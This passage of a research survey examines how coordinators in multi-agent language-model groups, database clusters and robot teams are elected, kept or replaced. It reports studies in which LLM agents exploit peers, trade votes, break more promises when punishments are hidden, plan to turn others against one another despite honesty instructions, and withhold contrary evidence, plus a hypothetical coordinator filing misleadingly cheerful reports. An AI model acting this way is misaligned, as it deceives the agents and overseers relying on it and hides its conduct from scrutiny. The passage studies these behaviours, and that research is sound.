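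In 440 of these cases, Sol chose to exploit and Luna did not. An algorithm sorted the models' written explanations by theme. Luna's explanations dealt mostly with the higher costs after members left, a theme with an average weight of 67.3 percent for Luna and 3.3 percent for Sol. Sol's dealt mostly with members coming and going and how many the centre would keep, a theme that averaged 64.5 percent for Sol and 15.0 percent for Luna. The explanations may not reflect what caused the decisions, but the difference between them fits the calculation above.

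The results are weak evidence of how often agents would exploit one another in ordinary work. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own payoff, with exploitation described neutrally as an "alternative treatment". Agents with a shared goal would have less reason to exploit one another. Sol also never had a simulation of its own, so it is unclear how a population of Sol agents would have behaved as they reacted to one another.

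### No experiment has varied the term

All ten simulations used terms of five rounds. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed *L* only in their calculations, so the fall from 16 agents to 3 is a prediction they did not test.

The other experiments with elected coordinators don't fill this gap. Seyedin and colleagues held an election every five rounds and did not try other intervals. They also compared elected managers with permanent ones and with managers that rotated every round. Groups with permanent managers cooperated the most and those with rotating managers the least. This is not good evidence for long terms, because every group in the comparison ran on a single model, and elected managers in such groups never lost the role, so they served as long as permanent ones did.

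Faulkner and colleagues found the opposite. Groups that elected a leader every cycle had 16.7 percent higher welfare than groups with a permanent leader. But results varied widely between permanent leaders. In one set of runs with GPT-4o, groups scored 220.6 under a permanent leader instructed to value the group's reward as well as its own, 101.2 under one instructed to outdo the others, and 178.6 on average with elections. Frequent elections may therefore have helped mainly by protecting groups from the worst leaders. However, the groups with elections also had four candidates with different instructions, so term length was not the only difference.

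Rerunning the simulations of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues with terms of 1 and 20 rounds would directly test their model. If it is right, large groups should have less exploitation with the shorter term. To test the cost formula, researchers could give identical teams the same long task with different terms and make the coordinator fail at a random round. They would also need to measure the work lost to reviews and handovers, because the formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of *c*.

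## Why sitting coordinators win re-election

A binding term only postpones the decision about a bad coordinator, because voters still have to choose someone else when it ends. In one set of experiments with language-model agents, Seyedin and colleagues found that the incumbent won 71 of 75 elections. This looks like role lock-in, but the voters may have had no better candidate.

### The Hierarchical Game

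The elections took place in the Hierarchical Game, which adds a manager to the public-goods game, a standard economics experiment. Each of five agents receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by 60 percent, and every agent gets an equal share. If all five contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute everything ends with 45.6 and leaves them with 25.6 each. Each agent therefore earns most by contributing nothing, although the group earns most if everyone contributes everything.

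The manager can change this calculation. It sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. In each round it can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishments and 10 on rewards, and each token spent takes three from an agent or gives it three. Keeping all 20 tokens gains an agent 13.6, so a five-token punishment, which takes away 15, is enough to make keeping them unprofitable.

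A game lasts 20 rounds, with an election every five. The incumbent first defends its record. All candidates then give speeches and can send private offers to individual voters. Each agent has one vote and may vote for itself. The candidate with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.

The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Without a manager or any messages, Claude agents always paid something, Grok agents did so 16 percent of the time, and Qwen agents never did. Twelve experiments then added messages, mixed groups, managers, salaries and other rules.

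The incumbent won all 27 elections in the same-model groups and 44 of 48 in groups that combined five of the six models. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group needs different models for its elections to work, but there were too few elections to support this. If incumbents in the same-model groups had lost at the mixed groups' rate of one in 12, they would still have had about a 10 percent chance of winning all 27. Elections within a game also influence one another, and at three or four per game, the 27 elections come from only seven to nine games.

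### Winning with two votes out of five

Seyedin and colleagues put the incumbents' success down to vote splitting, in which the manager's opponents spread their votes over several challengers.

Suppose B coordinates a group of five agents, A to E. A and B vote for B, while C, D and E each vote for themselves. B wins with two votes, although three of the five agents voted for someone else.

A run-off would add a second vote between the two leading candidates. C, D and E are tied for second place, so suppose a draw picks C. If D and E prefer C to B, C wins by three votes to two. If they prefer B, B wins by four votes to one, and the group has kept the candidate that most of its members wanted. The draw can change the result, because D might have beaten B even if C could not. If each agent ranked all the candidates, the result wouldn't depend on a draw, since the group could compare B with every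 challenger.

The study does not report the votes for each election, so it is hard to tell how many of the 71 wins a run-off would have changed. Vote splitting alone also does not explain the incumbents' success. If the second vote had gone to a random candidate each time, incumbents in the same-model groups would have won only about five of their 27 elections. Something must have drawn votes to the incumbents in particular, such as their records, their defence speeches or the rewards they could hand out.

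### Salaries and vote trading

In one experiment the manager received a salary of five tokens per round. This made private deals more common:

| Model | Deal offers without a salary | Deal offers with a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The figures are offers per 100 agent-rounds, where an agent-round is one agent playing one round. Offers became less frequent when the role instead cost the manager three tokens per round. Some of the examples that Seyedin and colleagues list as deals only propose that two agents pay the same amount into the pool, so not every offer was an attempt to buy a vote.

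An incumbent has an advantage in this trade because it can pay in advance. If B spends two reward tokens on A in every round, A gains six tokens per round and B still keeps three of its five salary tokens. A challenger can only promise to do the same after winning, and such promises are unreliable. The agents kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace from offer to reward. Voters broke 39 percent and managers broke 33 percent. The study does not show whether a deal ever decided an election.

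Some agents' honesty also depended on who could see the punishments. Under the open rule, everybody saw whom the manager punished, by how much and why. Under the anonymous rule, the punished agent saw only that it had lost tokens. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their promises about payments under the open rule, but broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent respectively under the anonymous rule. Qwen broke about 21 percent under both rules.

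These changes are small and come from a few games. For elections, the effect on voters may matter more, because they cannot judge how a manager uses its powers if they never see it punish or reward anyone. Comparing re-election rates under the two rules would test this.

### Whether a different manager would have helped

Five copies of one model probably manage about equally well, and it is not clear that having a manager mattered much in the same-model groups. Grok agents paid something 95 percent of the time when they could exchange messages but had no manager, and 100 percent of the time when they also had a manager. Qwen agents paid something 62 percent of the time with messages alone, and 56 to 76 percent of the time with a manager as well.

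The comparison between fixed, elected and rotating managers also gives little reason to want more turnover. Groups with fixed managers cooperated most, as the previous section mentioned, but the study counts any payment above zero as cooperation, even a single token. Average earnings per agent show a different order:

| Model | Fixed | Elected | Rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 340 | 334 | 340 |
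| Grok | 330 | 310 | 309 |
| Gemini | 323 | 328 | 326 |
| DeepSeek | 310 | 296 | 305 |
| GPT-4o | 279 | 270 | 305 |
| Qwen | 227 | 230 | 209 |
| Average | 302 | 295 | 299 |

Elected managers come last on average, but the three averages are within about 2 percent of one another. The elected managers never lost the role, so any difference between the first two columns must come from campaigning or chance. That difference is as large as 20 tokens for Grok. The study reports no measure of variation and had few trials per condition (five according to the main text, two to five according to the appendix), so most of the other gaps in the table could also be due to chance.

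The choice of manager made more difference when the manager and the workers ran on different models. A manager and four Qwen workers earned 1,439 tokens in total when the manager was Grok, but 1,254 when it was GPT-4o. Changing managers is free in this game, so a group that kept GPT-4o when Grok was available would probably have been locked in. This comparison is based on two trials per pairing.

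But the mixed groups may have kept good managers. All four changes of manager were between Claude and Grok, whose groups were among the top three under every type of manager in the table above. If those two also won most of the other elections, the voters usually had a good manager already. The mixed groups also had little to complain about, since their agents paid something at least 99 percent of the time. To find out whether the groups were locked in, researchers would need to replay the rounds after each election with the runner-up in charge.

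### Elections that protected a shared lake

Faulkner and colleagues reached a much more favourable view of elections with their simulation, AgentElect. Its agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, and the remaining fish then multiply by a random factor between one and three, up to the lake's limit. The game lasts six months but ends early if the stock falls too low.

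In the smaller groups, four of the eight agents are candidates and the other four are voters. The researchers gave the candidates different personalities. An altruistic candidate puts the others first, a prosocial one values both its own catch and the group's, an individualistic one values only its own, and a competitive one wants to do better than everyone else. Before each month's fishing, the candidates publish their plans and the voters elect a leader, whose plan guides the group.

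The headline gains of 55.4 percent in welfare (the group's total catch) and 128.6 percent in survival time are relative to groups with no leader, so they combine the effect of having a leader with the effect of electing one. Compared with groups that had a fixed leader, welfare rose by only 16.7 percent and survival time by 35.5 percent.

The researchers tested eight combinations of model, group size and instructions about honesty. Averaging their results with equal weight gives these catches:

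| Leadership | Average total catch in tons |
|---|---|
| Fixed prosocial leader | 187.5 |
| Elected leader | 171.5 |
| Fixed altruistic leader | 170.1 |
| Fixed individualistic leader | 140.8 |
| No leader | 119.8 |
| Fixed competitive leader | 100.8 |

On these averages, elections raised the catch by 43 percent and survival time by 58 percent compared with having no leader. Both gains are smaller than the headline figures, probably because those figures weight the runs differently.

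Most of the advantage of elections over fixed leadership comes from the poor results of competitive fixed leaders. Their groups usually emptied the lake in the first month, which gives a total catch of 100 tons. Without them, the average for fixed leaders rises from 150 to 166 tons, and elections are only about 3 percent better. A fixed prosocial leader beat the elected average in seven of the eight combinations. A designer who could reliably identify a prosocial agent would do better to appoint it, but elections are useful when the designer might pick the wrong agent.

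### Why the two studies disagree

Voters in AgentElect had an easier choice than those in the Hierarchical Game because the candidates differed by design and their plans often revealed how. One individualistic candidate openly wrote that it would set the other fishers against one another to get a larger share, even though its instructions told it to be honest and not to mention its character score. The candidates in the Hierarchical Game were either copies of one model or models that behaved much alike once they worked in a mixed group.

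The rules also reduced vote splitting. Candidates in AgentElect do not vote, so they cannot each vote for themselves and let the incumbent win with one ally. Most votes went to the prosocial and altruistic candidates, while the competitive one often got none.

The stakes also differed. A bad leader could persuade the group to destroy the lake in a month, and the damage would show up immediately in the survival score. In the Hierarchical Game, a weak manager only reduced earnings, and the others could often cooperate well anyway.

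The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Faulkner and colleagues report which kind of candidate the voters preferred, not how often the incumbent won. Turnover is a poor measure of whether elections work, because if the same prosocial agent won every month, AgentElect could have had as little turnover as the Hierarchical Game and still have produced good leaders.

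### When the role changes but the policy does not

Frequent turnover can be just as misleading. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which language-model workers decide how many hours to work and a planner sets their taxes. The workers elect the planner at the end of each tax year.

In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other planner. Each had a utility, which weighs after-tax income against the effort of working, of about 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 percent lower. The same two workers benefited throughout, although someone who counted only the changes of planner might have concluded that the elections were keeping planners accountable.

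A run-off would not have helped the third worker, because two votes out of three are already a majority. A ban on consecutive terms would not have helped either, since the other two could take turns. Giving every worker a turn as planner would have ended their control of the role, but it would also have given the role to any worker that was bad at it. It is unclear whether the three would have been better off in total under the third worker, so this may be unfairness rather than role lock-in.

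In another run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when a planner introduced a particularly good tax schedule and drifted under a poor one. Elections helped the workers find good policies but not keep them. The voters may also have had too little time to judge each planner. In a related experiment, workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to new taxes, and the standard tax year had 128, so a planner voted out after one year would have faced that vote almost as soon as workers had adjusted to its taxes.

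Both runs used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They show that these patterns can occur, but not how common they are among stronger models.

### Conformity and private facts

Voters may also keep a bad coordinator because they follow one another or never combine what they know. The experiments below tested how agents answer questions and agree on words, not whether they re-elect a coordinator, so applying their results to elections is an inference.

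Suppose B coordinates a larger coding group and writes a cheerful report after every round, which all the agents read. Only A knows that B assigned the same job twice, only C knows that its code failed because a database table was missing, and only D knows that B ignored a warning. Each fact alone looks like an isolated mistake, but together they show that B should be replaced. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts that everybody shares favour the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that its members hold separately. According to *Consilience* (2026), which presents a method for handling such cases, human groups tend to discuss shared facts much more than private ones.

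Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind, including hiring decisions. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 percent for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. An election could go wrong in the same way if each voter has seen a different failure.

Sharing a private fact may not be enough if the other agents have already made up their minds. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled a group in which most agents start with the wrong answer. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability *c*. If it does, it comes to believe the majority's answer with probability *a*. If it speaks up, the disagreement makes agents reconsider, and γ measures how much more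 often this leads them to the right answer than to the wrong one. The correct minority grows only if

$$(1-c)\gamma > ca.$$

The left side is what the minority gains when its members speak up, and the right side is what it loses when they go along with the majority. Solving for *c* gives the highest rate of silence at which the group can still recover:

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the limit is about 55 percent. If agents adopted the majority's view more readily, with *a* = 0.9, the limit would fall to 40 percent.

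In tests with nine models, discussion generally helped less the further a group exceeded its limit, although the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of tasks. Agents spoke up most when their private fact ruled out an option. A voter rarely has such clear evidence against a coordinator, since one bad assignment might be an accident. A secret ballot could help agents that hide their views, but not those that have come to share the majority's opinion.

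Following the majority can help a group. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), a study of collaboration among agents, found that groups gained when an agent switched to a better majority answer, but that a single switch to a worse one could turn the gain into a loss.

Models also conform more to a majority from their own group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed models seven identical wrong answers from supposed peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the peers had no labels, 16.7 percent when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6 percent when they belonged to another. A correct answer from one member of another group raised conformity to the model's own group to 21.4 percent. An outsider's warning about an incumbent might similarly backfire.

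This is probably a small part of the explanation. The models usually did not follow the wrong majority, and the increase for peers from the same model family was not statistically significant. It might still add to the blocs in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, where agents backed candidates with their own family label.

The two studies of conformity also found different effects of reasoning. When Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7 percent and most of the group effects disappeared. Mansuri and colleagues found that groups gained more from discussion with reasoning switched off. The difference may lie in the tasks, since an agent can reason its way to the answer to an ordinary test question but cannot work out a fact that only another agent knows. The reasoning models also tended to share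 evidence for their own answer and withhold contrary evidence.

Even a slight preference for the incumbent could decide an election when many copies of a model vote together. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. Groups sometimes strengthened the individual agents' existing preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference where the agents had almost none. Larger groups made more predictable choices. Two agents were enough to make the outcome certain in some cases, while others took about 10,000.

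For agents that want to agree on a leader, the sitting coordinator is an obvious choice. Researchers could test whether this is why it wins by running the same election twice, once with the incumbent marked and once with the candidates' records shown under random names. If the incumbent won only when voters could recognise it, its record would not explain the win.

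## Removing a coordinator that works badly but has not crashed

If voters tend to keep a bad coordinator, a group could instead remove it automatically whenever its work falls below some standard. Designers of distributed databases have tried several ways of doing this, because the elections described earlier only deal with crashes. A fail-slow leader still answers but works too slowly or too badly to be useful, and the other machines do not call an election as long as its heartbeats arrive.

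*Dynamic Tuning of Election Parameters for Timely Leader Failover* (2025) divides the downtime after a leader fails into detection time, which lasts until another machine notices the failure, and election time. If the leader is fail-slow, meaning it has slowed down but not crashed, the detection time may never end.

### Heartbeats from a slow leader

Ngo, Sen and Lloyd (2020), in *Tolerating Slowdowns in Replicated State Machines using Copilots*, tested a slow leader in a cluster of five machines. The leader sent a heartbeat every millisecond, and a monitoring program replaced it after 10 milliseconds of silence. They delayed everything the leader did by 40 milliseconds, except its heartbeats. The monitoring program did not replace the leader, and every command took 80 milliseconds longer, because each command passes through the leader twice, once on arrival and again after the other machines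 have confirmed it.

In another run, they also delayed the heartbeats, starting at 5 milliseconds and adding one millisecond every second. After two minutes, the leader was about 125 milliseconds behind, but each heartbeat still arrived roughly a millisecond after the previous one, so the gap was never long enough to trigger a replacement. In a third run, the leader was slow only in answering clients, the programs that send it commands. It answered the other machines at normal speed, so those machines detected no problem.

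The 10-millisecond limit was already far stricter than usual. According to Ngo and colleagues, real systems wait hundreds or thousands of milliseconds, because frequent elections overload a cluster and make it unstable. With a limit of one second, a leader could keep pausing for 900 milliseconds without losing the role.

### Aardvark's rising standard

A better trigger would depend on the leader's actual work. *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (Clement, Wong and colleagues, 2009) describes a protocol called Aardvark that has such a trigger. Aardvark is meant for clusters in which some machines may be Byzantine, meaning they can behave in any way, including maliciously. A cluster of four can tolerate one such machine. The leader decides the order of clients' requests and the others check each step, so a hostile leader cannot corrupt the results, but it can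 delay them.

Clement and colleagues wanted to stop a leader from "achieving tenure". In their prototype, the rules were:

1. For its first five seconds, a new leader only has to send the others a batch of requests at least every 40 milliseconds.
2. After that, the other machines also measure its throughput, the number of requests processed per second. It must reach 90 percent of the highest throughput seen under the last *n* leaders, where *n* is the number of machines.
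3. At each later checkpoint, the required throughput rises by 1 percent.
4. If the leader falls short, the others replace it with the next machine in line.

Even an excellent leader eventually loses the role. If its performance matches the previous record, the requirement exceeds that performance after about 11 checkpoints, since 0.9 × 1.01<sup>11</sup> is just above 1. A hostile leader that does the minimum needed to keep the role has to deliver about 95 percent of what a good one would.

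The researchers compared Aardvark with two older protocols, PBFT and Zyzzyva, when the leader delayed its messages. The figures are requests per second:

| Protocol | Peak, without faults | 1 ms delay | 10 ms delay | 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 5,041 | 4,853 | 1,097 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 27,776 | 5,029 | crashed |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,542 | 37,340 | 37,903 |

A one-millisecond delay by the leader reduced PBFT's throughput by 92 percent without triggering a replacement, while Aardvark never lost more than 4 percent. Without faults, Aardvark is much slower than the others, mostly because it requires digital signatures on clients' requests. Its leader changes reduce peak throughput by only about 3 percent, from 39,771 requests per second. A few requests also have to wait while the leader changes, but 99.99 percent of requests took less than 15 milliseconds.

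A leader can treat one client unfairly while total throughput stays high, so the machines also check whether the leader keeps passing over one client's requests. In a test with an unfair leader, Aardvark processed 358 requests per second for the neglected client and 465 for the others. PBFT processed 1.25 for the neglected client and 1,446 for the others. A group of agents might need a similar check, since a coordinator could keep total output high while giving one agent all the unwanted jobs.

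Aardvark bases its standard on recent performance, which causes trouble when demand changes. Ben Mokhtar, Aublin and Quéma (2013), in *Robust BFT Protocols*, object that it works only under constant load. Suppose clients send 1,000 requests per second overnight and 30,000 in the morning. The requirement is still about 900, so a hostile leader can process 1,000 requests per second and keep the role while the rest pile up. When demand falls in the evening, there are too few requests for any leader to meet the requirement set during the day, so the cluster replaces several healthy leaders before the busy period drops out of its records.

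### Comparing the leader with its rivals

A slow leader is hard to identify, according to *On the Security of Permissioned Blockchain Solutions for IoT Applications* (2021), because the other machines don't know how fast an honest leader would be under the same conditions. RBFT, the protocol that Ben Mokhtar and colleagues propose, runs several leaders at once so that the machines can compare their speeds.

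A cluster of four machines runs two copies of the ordering protocol, each with its leader on a different machine. Both copies order the same requests, but the cluster carries them out only in the main copy's order. Every machine counts how many requests each copy has ordered, and asks for a change of leaders if the main copy falls behind the backup by more than a set threshold. Once three of the four machines have asked, the cluster replaces both leaders. Changes in demand affect both copies equally, so the comparison remains fair.

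A hostile leader could try to pass the test by slowing down its rivals instead of speeding up. *RBFT* describes an attack in which a hostile main leader's allies send invalid messages to the honest machines and withhold their own work from the backup copy. RBFT's throughput fell by about 3 percent under attack, while earlier protocols lost at least 78 percent.

The 78 percent figure and Aardvark's good results come from different tests. Clement and colleagues used fixed delays and kept the cluster fully loaded, while RBFT's designers looked for the most damaging attacks, including ones that exploit changing demand. Aardvark's results are therefore better evidence of how it handles an ordinary slow machine than of how it handles an opponent that knows the rules.

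RBFT does a lot of extra work to make this comparison. *FnF-BFT* (2020) points out that the number of messages per request grows with the square of the number of machines, so ten times as many machines need about a hundred times as many messages. This is manageable in a cluster of four but a serious limitation in a large one.

### Taking turns, and choosing by record

A cluster can avoid judging its leader by rotating the role. In the usual form of HotStuff, a 2019 protocol that several blockchains have adapted, each leader makes one proposal, and the next leader collects the votes on it before making its own proposal. The number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of machines, even when a leader fails, but each decision needs one more round of voting than in PBFT. A leader loses the role when its turn ends or when the other machines have waited too long for it.

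Rotation limits how many turns a bad leader gets, but not necessarily how much time it wastes. Suppose four machines take turns leading, each turn normally lasts one millisecond, and the others wait up to 40 milliseconds before skipping a leader. If one hostile machine always takes 39 milliseconds, a full cycle lasts 42 milliseconds instead of four, and throughput falls by about 90 percent. If each turn lasted exactly one second instead, the hostile machine could waste at most a quarter of the time.

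Spinning, an older protocol, changes leaders after every batch of requests and temporarily bars any leader whose turn ends in failure. However, a leader that always finishes just before the time limit can keep its place. *FnF-BFT* puts the maximum loss under Spinning at 78 percent or more, and notes that Spinning's designers had tested it only against leaders that delay their work, which is just one thing a hostile leader can do.

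Rotation can also replace one slow leader with another. The ledger software described in Hyperledger Indy's *Overview of the system* uses a version of RBFT and replaces a leader that slows down, but the role goes to the next machine in line. If three machines out of ten are slow and the order is random, a slow leader's successor has a two-in-nine chance of also being slow. Xie, Er-Rahmadi and colleagues (2026) report that blind rotation frequently selects slow or unavailable machines in systems that run several groups in parallel, and propose choosing leaders with an optimisation model instead.

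*SEER* (2021) similarly argues that Raft elections should take performance into account. In a cluster of three machines, unusual network delay at the leader slowed reads and writes for the whole cluster. If one of the other two had a better connection, electing it would have avoided the problem, but Raft's random election timers don't account for connection quality.

Reputation schemes use past behaviour to decide who may lead. Carousel, designed for protocols like HotStuff, picks from the machines whose votes appear in recent decisions and leaves out the latest leaders. It uses only records that all the machines have already agreed on, because they could follow different leaders if they calculated different results. Carousel excludes crashed machines with little extra work, but a machine can vote promptly and still serve clients slowly, as in the third run by Ngo and colleagues.

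Scoring machines on how they led would be more informative, but only machines that have led would have a score. A good machine that was slow during a brief network problem might never be elected again. A hostile machine could also build up a good record before it starts causing delays. Letting old scores fade would give the good machine another chance, but also any machine that had led badly.

### Two leaders at once

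Ngo and colleagues argue that any method that relies on detecting a slow leader acts too late, because the cluster runs slowly until the problem is detected and then stops work while it changes leaders. Their protocol, Copilot, always has two leaders, so work can continue through one if the other is slow.

A client sends each command to both leaders. Each leader adds the command to its own list and notes how far the other leader's list has got. The machines use these notes to merge the two lists into one ordered list, which contains every command twice. Each command has an ID number, so the machines can carry out the first copy and skip the second.

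If one leader waits more than 10 milliseconds for an unfinished entry in the other's list, it finishes the entry itself. The slow leader keeps its role and loses only that piece of work, so a false alarm does little harm. Problems are also harder to miss than with a heartbeat, because the trigger is a command that somebody is waiting for.

When one leader stopped for 40 milliseconds, the longest delay for any command was 12.6 milliseconds in Copilot, 25 in the system with the fast monitor and 40.1 in an ordinary system. When one leader remained slow throughout the experiment, Copilot's median delay stayed within 0.6 milliseconds of normal and its 99th percentile within 4 milliseconds. Copilot also stayed close to its normal speed in the three runs that the monitor had missed.

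In return, when no machines were slow, Copilot's maximum throughput was about 8 percent lower than that of Multi-Paxos, a standard protocol with one leader, and 13 percent lower when Multi-Paxos used an option that sends fewer messages. Copilot guarantees normal speed only if no more than one machine is slow. It also assumes that machines follow the rules, so a hostile machine could exploit the takeovers.

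Sadoghi (2019) proposes reducing dependence on one leader more broadly by running many copies of a protocol at once. The machines propose transactions independently, so no single machine determines how fast the whole system runs. Unlike RBFT's backups, which only provide a comparison, the extra copies do useful work.

### When a healthy leader looks bad

All these triggers can misfire, because a machine assesses the leader through a network that may itself be faulty. In Raft, long network delays can start an election while the leader is alive, as *From Consensus to Chaos* (2026) notes. The Cloudflare outage of 2 November 2020, which Lianza and Snook reconstruct in *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, shows how much damage a false alarm can do.

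The faulty switch affected a small database that used Raft. Machine 1 lost contact with machine 3, the leader, but both could still reach machine 2. Machine 1 therefore repeatedly called elections and voted for itself, while machine 2 kept voting for machine 3. Machine 3 was healthy throughout, and the elections stopped when the switch recovered after six minutes.

By then, it had caused a second false alarm. Two groups of larger databases relied on the small one to report which of their machines was the main one. While the small database could not accept changes, they could not report that their main machines were healthy, so the software automatically promoted replacements. The promotions worked, but because of a bug, each one required the software to rebuild all the other copies of the data.

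One group recovered quickly. In the other, which handled logins, the new main machine also had to do the work of the missing copies. At times, only 75 percent of requests from customers' programs succeeded, and Cloudflare's control panel was up to 80 times slower than usual. These problems lasted for hours after the switch recovered.

Requiring a majority to agree that the leader has failed would have prevented the repeated elections, since only machine 1 had lost contact. RBFT has such a rule, and pre-vote has a similar effect in Raft. But a majority can miss a real problem, for example if the leader is slow only when responding to clients.

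For the larger databases, waiting ten minutes before promoting a replacement would have been enough. Cloudflare's engineers had been proud that promotion happened automatically within a minute, and they changed the settings after the incident. The short wait would have made sense if a promotion had been as easy to recover from as they expected. When recovery can take hours, it makes sense to wait longer before deciding that a promotion is needed.

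Lianza and Snook first called the fault Byzantine, but later added that specialists considered it an omission fault, in which messages go missing. A cluster can survive omission faults without the resource-intensive protections that Aardvark and RBFT use against hostile machines.

### Measuring a plan

A group of agents could try to copy these methods. In the coding task, output fell from ten pieces per round to four under B. A rule like Aardvark's that required nine pieces per round would remove B after one round.

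However, B decides what counts as a piece. If it splits every job into three, the same work becomes 12 pieces and B passes easily. A database leader can't do this, because the clients decide what a request is.

Small numbers also make false alarms more likely. If a good coordinator averages ten pieces per round, with a standard deviation of one, it falls below nine in about one round in six. Aardvark processes tens of thousands of requests per second, so random variation is a much smaller share of its count. If requests arrived independently at 38,667 per second, the standard deviation of a one-second count would be about 0.5 percent of the average. A group of agents would have to average many rounds to get a measurement that precise, and the task might be over by then.

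Rotation avoids the measurement but reduces output much more than it would in a database. If A, B and C take turns, B's bad rounds reduce output by an average of two pieces per round. If the role changes hands every round, the handovers reduce it by another five, for a total loss of seven, compared with six if B kept the role permanently. With turns of five rounds, the total loss falls to three, which would be tolerable for a group that cannot tell which agent is the problem.

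RBFT's comparison is harder to transfer to agent groups because its backup leader can order requests without the cluster carrying them out, and the ordering alone shows how fast the leader is. The closest equivalent would be the rival plans suggested earlier, but the group could be certain which plan was better only by following both, which would roughly double the work.

Two permanent coordinators would cause a different problem, because they could give conflicting instructions. Copilot's leaders receive the same commands, and the machines can recognise a duplicate by its number and skip it. But if A tells C to store prices in whole cents and B tells C to use decimals, C can't skip either instruction as a duplicate. If C always followed the first instruction to arrive, the faster coordinator would be in charge, even if the other had the better plan.

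In Aardvark and RBFT, the other machines measure the leader's work themselves, but a language-model coordinator may write the reports by which the group judges it. The group could instead use test results and the workers' own records of jobs they had to redo, as long as the coordinator could not edit them or choose the tests. In the simulations by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the software detected with certainty when a centre had exploited a member, but no program can detect a bad plan with the same certainty.

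Even accurate measurements can lead a group to blame the wrong coordinator. Suppose B, as coordinator in round two, tells the group to store prices as decimals. The tests pass until round six, when the agents connect the shop to the payment company's system, which accepts only whole cents. If A has taken over by then, output falls during A's term, and a rule based only on recent output will remove A.

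## How robot teams take over and give up roles

Software agents lose context when a role passes to another agent. Robots can also lose travel time, because the new robot has to get to the work. Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of a chemical spill, each 10 metres away, and drive at half a metre per second, so either could reach it in 20 seconds. Every five seconds, the team gives the job to the robot with the higher battery reading. If the batteries are equally full, sensor noise determines the choice each time, and the robot that sets out first has a one-in-eight chance of arriving before it loses the job. If each robot drives back whenever it loses the job, the two could keep swapping for a long time.

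Choosing the nearer robot would mostly avoid this. After five seconds, the first robot is 2.5 metres closer than the other, and the gap soon exceeds any likely measurement error. This lead acts like hysteresis with a margin that grows as the robot drives.

Much of the research on how long team members should wait before taking over a teammate's role is about ordinary jobs, but the same question applies to coordinators. The robot teams of Yu and colleagues did not face it because they voted once and kept the winner as coordinator.

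### Impatience and acquiescence

Parker (1994), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation*, describes ALLIANCE, control software for robot teams in which no robot is in charge. Each robot regularly broadcasts what it is doing. It also keeps a number, called its motivation, for every job it can do, and starts a job when that number reaches a threshold. For a robot that is waiting, the rule is

$$m(t) = m(t-1) + r,$$

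where *m* is the motivation and *r* is the rate of impatience. The motivation goes back to zero if the job no longer needs doing, if the robot starts another job, or when the robot first hears that a particular teammate has started this one.

The rate is high if nobody is doing the job. It is low while a teammate reports doing it, but only for a limited time. If the robot's sensors still show after that time that the job needs doing, the high rate applies again, whatever the teammate reports.

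Acquiescence is the opposite rule, under which a robot drops a job it is failing at. It has two time limits. After the first, the robot gives up the job if another robot has announced that it is doing the same one. After the second, which would normally be longer, it gives up the job even if no other robot has started it, so that it can try something more useful.

Parker's *ALLIANCE* gives the example of two robots unloading a truck. Robot A carries boxes to a storage area, and robot B takes them from there to a conveyor belt. Then A's camera gets dirty and A can no longer find the boxes. It keeps reporting that it is unloading, but B sees that no boxes are arriving and eventually takes over. A database leader in A's position could have kept its role by sending heartbeats. In ALLIANCE, a robot's reports protect its role only for a while, because its teammates also check whether the work is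 getting done.

The robots don't negotiate or bid for jobs, which Parker acknowledges may make them less efficient. But if a robot needed permission to start, a radio failure could stop the whole team. At one robot competition, interference from wireless microphones and lighting dimmers badly disrupted several robots.

### A takeover with numbers

Parker tested ALLIANCE on small wheeled robots that had to find a simulated chemical spill of ten pucks, move the pucks across a room and report their progress about every four minutes. In the two-robot version, RED usually searched for the spill, because GREEN had broken side sensors and had to use a less reliable search method. When Parker interfered with RED's search, GREEN took over the search and RED gave it up.

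To illustrate such a takeover with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 100, GREEN's motivation rises by 1 per second at the low rate and 8 at the high rate, and GREEN's patience with RED lasts 60 seconds. RED gives up a job after 40 seconds if another robot has started it.

| Time | What happens | GREEN's motivation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | RED announces that it is searching | 0 |
| 60 seconds | GREEN's patience runs out and the high rate applies | 60 |
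| 65 seconds | GREEN starts searching and announces it; RED gives up | 100 |

If RED had crashed after 20 seconds, GREEN would have taken over sooner. Suppose GREEN treats five seconds of silence as a sign that a teammate has stopped working. GREEN's motivation would have been 25 at that point and, at the high rate, would have reached 100 after about 34 seconds. GREEN therefore waits almost twice as long for a robot that is still reporting as for one that has gone silent.

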